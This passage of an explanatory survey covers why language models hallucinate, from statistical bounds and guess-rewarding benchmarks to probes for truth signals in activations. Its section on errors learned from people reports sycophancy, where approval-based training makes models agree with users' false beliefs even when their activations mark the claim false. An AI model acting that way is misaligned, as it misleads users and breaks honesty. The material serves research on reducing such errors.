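More data doesn't necessarily help, because in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear often, and models do rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. But they have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, and most publications appear in many places, so something else must cause those errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest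 limited capacity, since the network's parameters have to encode a great deal besides titles.

### From generating to judging

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers errors of every kind by linking the task of producing valid statements to the task of recognising them. Producing valid statements is in a sense harder, because anyone with a model that put its probability only on valid statements could use it to tell which statements are valid.

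To make this exact, they define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn at random from all plausible errors. Let $V$ be the number of plausible valid statements and $E$ the number of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$. If the training text is free of errors, then

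$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

For a person whose birthday the model never saw, one of the 365 candidate statements is true and 364 are false. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is therefore $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate of 364/365 is also 99.7%.

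Kalai and colleagues then prove a version of the lunch result that allows for prompts and for "I don't know". It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it. If $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, then with at least 99% probability

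$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

If a calibrated base model is trained on a billion examples about birthdays, and a fifth of them appear only once, it errs at least 19% of the time. The paper also describes an efficient training algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of about $s$, the fraction of examples that appear only once, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

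The bound holds even if the training text includes plenty of "I don't know." Those admissions show what the writers didn't know, so a network can learn little from them about the gaps in its own information.

Some errors come from how a model processes text rather than from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

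### Why the bounds allow a model that abstains

Neither result makes hallucination inevitable, despite the title of the 2023 paper. Both bounds subtract a term for miscalibration, so a model can avoid them by imitating its training text less accurately.

Suppose the text answers questions about obscure birthdays with a date 90% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. A model that always says "I don't know" never errs. Used as a classifier, it accepts that reply and rejects every date, including the true one, so its misclassification rate is 45%. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, compared with 0.1 in the text, so $\delta$ is 0.9. The lower bound on its error rate is therefore $0.9 - 2/364 - 0.9$, which is slightly below zero and so allows a model that makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers questions using a database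 and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

Pre-training pushes a model away from this solution. Whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training tends to remove the gap. Even a base model with a perfect internal signal for "this fact was never in the training text" would still generate dates, because a date usually comes next. Post-training can break this pattern, since it no longer rewards the model for matching the text. Breaking the pattern is compatible with training a model to state calibrated confidence. A model that declines to name a birthday, or names one with a confidence of 1 in 365, imitates obituaries poorly but makes no overconfident claim.

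### Exams that reward guessing

If post-training can teach abstention, why do post-trained models still guess? Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect to earn

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

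from answering. This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right expects 0.6 points from answering, one that is 60% likely expects to lose 0.6, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would actually set it at two-thirds. The 2026 paper has the correct figure.)

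Most tests set $t$ to zero, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing. Even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Training that rewards only correct final answers directly creates the same incentive to guess. Benchmarks spread this incentive further because developers compare scores to choose data, training methods and other things.

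Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring rule matters. Kalai and colleagues report how both models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns, calculated from those results, give each model's points per 100 questions under different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
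| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If wrong answers carry a substantial penalty, o4-mini scores far lower. But GPT-5-thinking-mini also guesses too often for a user who needs to be 75% sure. With the penalty set for that user, it scores below 0, which is what a model that never answered would score.

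In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues test whether changing the exam would change which methods developers adopt. They applied a simple method for reducing hallucination to four leading models of late 2025. The model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This cut errors in all four models but lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer watching the usual leaderboard would have rejected the method. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and marked the answers by that rule, the method helped every model under every penalty they tried, including zero.

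But stating the rule didn't make the models good at following it. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several other experiments that found the same weakness. In one, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure. In another, models abstained about equally often whatever the stated penalty, and discarding the answers with low stated confidence improved the results. Those models' stated confidence was informative, but it didn't affect their decision to answer.

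Developers can also build the penalty into training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a model trained with a fixed penalty learns only one threshold for how confident it must be to answer, and a pharmacist and a quiz player need different thresholds. Earlier attempts to train a single model to follow a threshold given in the prompt worked poorly, but the same paper reports a training method that allows fine-grained control of the threshold.

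Calibration rewards can also serve both, since a user who sees a reliable confidence can apply any threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging suitably scaled threshold scores over all values of $t$ gives the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues use, which is correctness minus the Brier score. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that weighted averages of threshold scores never give a model a reason to misreport its confidence or to answer wrongly on purpose.

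### Errors learned from people

Both bounds assume training text without mistakes, but a network trained on real text also learns to repeat popular misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans called these errors "imitative falsehoods" and built a test for them, TruthfulQA, from questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. The larger models the researchers tried in 2021 were generally less truthful than the smaller ones, presumably because they imitated the misconceptions better. Post-training has since made models repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest.

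A popular mistake that a model has learned from human text is harder to catch than a birthday it has made up. When a model has no information about a date, it tends to give different dates on different attempts, and it can use its low confidence as a signal to abstain. But it repeats a popular mistake each time with high confidence, so the answer easily passes a 75% confidence threshold.

Rewarding models for human approval also leads to sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear. Suppose a user mentions a false belief while asking for advice, and one response corrects it while another goes along with it. If the person rating the responses shares the belief, can't check it, or prefers being agreed with, they will rate the agreeable response higher, and training will make such responses more likely. A model trained this way may state a falsehood even if its activations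 mark the claim as false, so sycophancy is a different failure from not having learned the truth.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. It partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. More careful post-training can reduce the effect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less prone to hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6.

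### Error rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience is one of the few prominent leaderboards that penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and usually only an expert would know the answers. Models get no search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

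A second model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it uses a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The test also reports a "hallucination rate":

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

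The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining or giving a partial answer, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2 has a hallucination rate of 80%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 18 wrong and abstains on 72 has a rate of only 20%, although it gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

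In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the same test with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

The company then removed questions that had become too easy and launched the harder version in October. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on this version, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The rest of this table follows from the published figures by simple arithmetic.

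| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

In a year, the share of questions that the most accurate models answered wrong fell from about half to about one in eight, even though the later figure comes from a question set that most models find harder. Most of the drop came from getting more questions right. When Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it abstains. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, which suits a user who needs to be 90% sure, it would score −29, while abstaining on every question would score 0.

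Other models abstain much more. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, 4%, so it gave a wrong answer to at most about 4% of all the questions. But it also answers fewer questions. Its net score is below the leaders', so it can't have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Whether it is more useful than the leaders depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

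LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, and on the original set a model with about a billion parameters had a rate of 1%. The likely explanation, from Kalai and colleagues, is that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to determine which of its answers are reliable. A low hallucination rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at judging its own answers.

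*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives similar results on an internal set of difficult factual questions. The model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong, so it erred about twice as often as it expressed doubt.

### What web search changes

Anthropic ran these tests without web search, as Artificial Analysis did, so the tests measure what a model can recall. Users whose assistant can look things up should see fewer errors about obscure facts. A search may quickly find a birthday that appeared once, or never, in the training text. Kalai and Vempala note that looking facts up can help even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text, because a database doesn't garble what it stores.

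Search also changes the kind of error that remains. The lunch argument depends on the model having no way to check an unseen fact. Once the relevant page is in the prompt, a false statement about its contents contradicts text the model can check. Models still make such errors, though Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason for them.

But Jackson and colleagues point out that a model may search for the wrong thing if it doesn't recognise an acronym, and may not search when it needs to if it is poorly calibrated. Search also doesn't help a model count letters, and some questions have no answer online.

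As in an exam, if "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, a model whose search finds nothing useful can still raise its expected score by guessing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore proposes grading products that answer from retrieved documents by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting 4 for a wrong one, so that answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

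## How have researchers found signs of truth inside a network?

Researchers look for signs of truth in a network's activations, mainly with probes, so that they can check answers nobody can grade. The probes in the calibration experiments predicted whether the model's own answer was right, but in most early work on truth, the model only read statements that people had written.

### How to build a probe

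The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Collect statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", with about as many true ones as false ones.
2. Run each statement through the model without changing its parameters, and save the vector at one layer and one token. Researchers usually choose the last word or the full stop, because attention only looks backwards and earlier tokens can't contain information about the whole statement.
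3. Fit a classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from these vectors.
4. Test the classifier on a topic that wasn't in its training data.

The last step matters because each vector contains thousands of numbers, which makes it easy to find patterns that have nothing to do with truth. If most statements ending in "China" were false, for example, a probe could score well by detecting that word.

The most common classifier is logistic regression. For an activation vector $x$, it calculates

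$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training chooses both to minimise the average of $-\ln p$ over the true statements and $-\ln(1-p)$ over the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the classifier, called a linear probe, labels a statement true if its vector lies far enough along that direction. If the probe works on many kinds of statements, $\theta$ is a candidate for a truth direction.

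An even simpler method takes the average vector of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average vector of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Truth shifts the vector by (2, 0) and falsehood by (−2, 0), while an unrelated feature, such as whether the city is large, adds either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The true statements are at (3, 1) and (1, −1), and the false ones at (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The difference in means is (4, 0), which points in the direction of truth. Logistic regression gives the direction (1, −1) because this cancels out city size and leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

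Logistic regression therefore classifies better here, but it shows less accurately how the network represents truth. To get the logistic probe to classify the average false statement as true, we would have to add (2, −2), which moves the statement to (0, −2), where there are no real statements. Adding the difference in means moves it onto the average true statement.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed difference-in-means probes for this reason. When they test a probe on the same kind of data it was built from, they correct for unrelated features by using $\sigma(\theta^T \Sigma^{-1} x)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors vary within each group. This tilts the boundary much as logistic regression does but keeps $\theta$ as the candidate direction.

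### Classifiers trained on labelled statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) followed the four steps with 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They took most of the true statements from tables, such as one listing hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and made false ones by using a value from another row, such as 34. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could also use nonlinear patterns. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

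With Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right 83% of the time on average at the best layer tested, ranging from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. With OPT-6.7B, an older and weaker model, it was right 71% of the time. When the researchers asked OPT-6.7B directly whether the statements were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, accuracy was only about 54%. So the activations contained information that didn't show up in this model's answers.

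In a handful of examples, the classifier didn't just detect how probable the text was, which had been one worry. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier gave the first statement a 3% chance of being true and the second a 62% chance.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested their classifier on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had written. Its accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after they used some of the statements to choose a better threshold. They didn't test lying, despite the paper's title, because they had no evidence that the model took any of its false statements to be false when it wrote them.

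In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 classifiers per layer and got almost the same results. But they objected that some of the false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras flying, and that random substitutions rarely resemble a model's own mistakes. They found it harder to get good results on statements that models had generated.

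### Searching without labels

A probe trained on labels learns to predict the labeller's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by using logic instead of labels. Exactly one answer to a clear yes-or-no question is right, so their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two answers opposite truth values.

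They write out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and record the activations for both versions. They then subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors, and likewise for "No", because otherwise the most obvious difference would be the word itself. A linear probe turns the two vectors into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each version is true. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

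$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. By itself, it would allow the probe to answer 50% to everything. The second term is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero, which forces the probe to be decisive. By itself, it would allow the probe to call everything false. A few cases show how the terms work together:

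| Probability that "Yes" is right | Probability that "No" is right | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined with "and".

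The researchers tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, excluding one model that had trained on most of these sets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one answer, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. A direction found using only Amazon reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% on the other sets, which suggests that it wasn't specific to one task. But several of the sets asked for classifications, such as the topic of an article or whether a review was positive, so "true" often just meant "correctly classified".

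Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The network still seemed to encode the right answers while giving wrong ones. The unusual prompt may have confused the model without making it imitate errors, since a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. Most of the other models weren't misled.

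Burns and colleagues didn't test models that were actively lying. Nothing in their loss is specific to truth, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent feature that fits the loss may not be the model's knowledge.

### Three kinds of evidence in The Geometry of Truth

By late 2023, critics had shown that some truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner data, made up of simple, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They also included negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or". They studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

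To find out which activations to examine, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and then swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. Swapping in any of three groups of activations made the model more likely to answer "TRUE". One group was over the city's name, and another was at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The third was over the end of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the model stored the statement's truth in this third group.

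They first plotted these activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method doesn't use the labels, yet true and false statements formed separate groups in the two larger models. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both separated in the same direction.

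Next, Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes transferred between subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. They also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These probes could tell true statements from false ones where true statements tended to be likely, but did worse than chance on some sets where they weren't. After "The city of Paris is not in", for instance, the most likely country is France, which makes the statement false. So the truth probes must have used something besides how likely the text was.

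The third kind of evidence came from interventions. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations over the end of a false statement about a Spanish word, then measured how the model's answer changed. If $D$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, after}} - D_{\text{false, before}}}{D_{\text{true, before}} - D_{\text{false, before}}}$$

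If $D$ is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, raising it to 0.3 for the false ones gives an effect of 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements tests the reverse. These were the effects of directions found in statements about cities and their negations, with directions from likely and unlikely text for comparison:

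| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first three probes were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the difference in means changed the model's answers far more. A probe can therefore be accurate even if the model makes little use of its direction. The last row is puzzling because probes for likely text were poor at recognising truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this one worked because correct translations are also very likely text.

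These interventions show that the model uses the direction when asked to label a statement as true or false, but not whether it also uses the direction when writing its own answers. Marks and Tegmark add that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" because their statements are uncontroversial.

### Where the signal appears

Azaria and Mitchell compared five layers in the second half of each network, which gave an early indication of where the signal is strongest:

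| Layer (of 32) | Llama 2 7B, statements it read | OPT-6.7B, statements it read | OPT-6.7B, statements it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 65% | 56% |
| 20 | 81% | 71% | 60% |
| 24 | 76% | 69% | 61% |
| 28 | 73% | 65% | 64% |
| 32 | 71% | 64% | 62% |

They expected the middle layers to be the best place to look, because the first layers would deal with the details of the text and the last ones would focus on the next token. The results for statements the models read fit this expectation. For statements that OPT-6.7B had written, the best layer was later, and they had no explanation for this.

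*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on early layers mostly pick up whether a statement is negated. By the middle layers, the dominant direction separates true statements from false ones, with or without "not". Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change in the 13-billion-parameter Llama model. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in the opposite direction to their negations. In later layers, the two directions were at right angles, and finally they aligned. One possible explanation is that early layers encode whether two words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, and later layers use this to work out whether the whole statement is true. If so, complicated statements should take more layers, and both papers found that they do.

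*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares each model's truth direction with and without extra context in the prompt. In all four models tested, the two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and most similar around the middle layers or somewhat later. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also finds that Gemma-2-2B represents truthfulness most strongly in its middle layers, and sentiment and toxicity in later ones.

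But no single layer is best for every purpose. In *DePass* (2025), accuracy rose with depth in several Llama and Qwen models and often exceeded 90% in the middle-to-late layers. Two papers from 2026 got different results for the same model, the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that detectors of wrong short answers worked best around layers 32 to 38. In *PARALLAX* (2026), AUROC on a different hallucination test kept rising, from 0.74 at layer 16 to 0.90 at layer 68, the deepest tried. The tests and detectors differed, so the best depth probably depends on what researchers want to detect. It also varies between models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found the best layer for detecting hallucinations 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small and 85% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.

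The exact choice of layer may not matter much once the signal has formed. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* reports that moving two layers away from the chosen one typically lowered AUROC by only half a point (on a scale of 100). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found little difference between probes placed halfway through, three-quarters of the way through and at the end of nine models. Combining layers can help more. In *HalluTracer* (2026), averaging the probe scores from every layer beat the best single layer in all 18 comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.2 points of AUROC. In *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026), Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues used only the changes from one layer to the next, and this outperformed conventional probes in their tests.

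A probe that reads a single token also assumes that the token carries the truth signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be true or false until "Latvia" appears, and that the network may not carry the signal all the way to the full stop. Their probe therefore examines every token and learns which ones are informative. It also has a third category, "neither", for statements the model can't have learned anything about, such as ones about invented cities. In 16 models, they found that the directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so a single line from false to true may be too simple. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) similarly found that, across 14 small models, the more facts a model couldn't produce, the more a single direction missed compared with a full linear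 probe.

### Why training might create a truth direction

Pre-training rewards a network for predicting text, not for labelling statements as true or false, but Azaria and Mitchell suggested that such labels could help with prediction. For example, the words "this is an old misconception" are more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" than "The Earth orbits the sun".

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea into a theory in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write that the Earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

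The evidence came from news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled "false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because a "false" label usually marks an event that the article reports as not having happened, which isn't the same as a false claim.

Their main evidence comes from a toy transformer with one layer. Each training example has four tokens, a subject and an attribute followed by another subject and attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. The first pair therefore reveals whether to expect a correct attribute in the second. If there are many possible attributes, a network that uses this clue improves its prediction of the last token by an average of

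$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) \ \text{bits}$$

This is one full bit if half of the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The toy network works out whether the first pair is true by comparing the attribute it has memorised with the one it reads. In the simplest case, the first pair adds the following to the residual stream, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers:

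$$\beta\,(\text{memorised attribute} - \text{stated attribute}) + \alpha\,(\text{subject matching the stated attribute} - \text{stated subject})$$

For "France, Paris", both brackets are zero. For "France, Rome", the first leaves Paris minus Rome and the second leaves Italy minus France, which makes the vector longer. The network then rescales all vectors to the same length, so everything else in the vector is larger after a true pair than after a false one. This makes the network more confident in its memorised answer to the pair that follows a true one, and lets a linear probe separate true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could do this in their toy model without the rescaling, because the leftover differences point in a different direction for each false pair.

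They then trained a one-layer network with fewer built-in assumptions on examples that were 99% true. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training data. True and false examples suddenly became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network stopped predicting a correct attribute after a false pair. The separation still emerged when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same two phases.

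The theory also fits some behaviour of full-sized models. The probability Llama-3-8B gave to the correct last word of a sentence was about 4.6 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding a truth direction to the model's activations tended to raise the probability again after false sentences.

But when Ravfogel and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training, the two phases overlapped:

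| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The probe, which had to predict whether the preceding sentences were true, improved while the model was still memorising facts, possibly because real training keeps introducing new facts. The researchers also found no sign that rescaling created the separation in Pythia, where it built up gradually over many layers. They therefore present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, probably not the only one.

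In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. A network trained on text that usually pairs a subject with the wrong attribute would learn to treat the wrong one as true. The theory explains how a network could learn to separate statements that agree with most of its training text from statements that don't. It doesn't settle whether anything in a real network tracks truth when most of the training text about a subject is wrong.

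## Do these internal signals track truth or something that usually goes with it?

A probe that separates true statements about cities from false ones has found a real pattern in the network's activations. The pattern might track what the model represents as true, or something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people write the claim down. Which one it tracks matters when the two differ, as they do when a model repeats a popular mistake or tells a lie.

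### Four standards

In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards that a representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have good information.
- Coherence: it respects logic. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects and contexts.
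- Use: the network relies on it when producing text.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy is the easiest to meet, and the probes of Marks and Tegmark meet it for simple facts. But accuracy can't require being right about every sentence. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) uses a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that no probe can capture truth completely, because some sentences are about the probe itself. One example is "This probe labels this sentence false." If the probe labels the sentence true, the sentence is false, and if the probe labels it false, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. This limit is real, but we can infer little from it about how well a probe will do on medical claims.

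### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann had tested coherence a year earlier. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, and got good results on ordinary statements. But five of the six classifiers did worse than chance on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy stayed poor even after they added 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some other feature that goes with truth in the training statements.

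Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered a less pessimistic explanation in 2024. They proposed that truth affects the activations along two axes. One separates true from false in all statements. The other does so in affirmative statements but flips when the statement contains "not". Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation vector is

$$x = t\,g + t\,s\,v$$

where $t$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $s$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, $g$ is the general truth axis and $v$ is the polarity axis. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 2)$. The difference between the average true and the average false affirmative statement is then (2, 4), so a probe fitted to affirmative statements points along (1, 2). The last two columns give each statement's score under that probe and under one that points along the general axis.

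| Statement | Truth | Activations | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If the training data includes equal numbers of both kinds, the polarity parts cancel in the averages, so the probe points along (1, 0) and classifies all four correctly.

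The second number in each vector is positive whenever the statement mentions Paris and France together, with or without "not", so the polarity axis may be the same early-layer signal for words that belong together.

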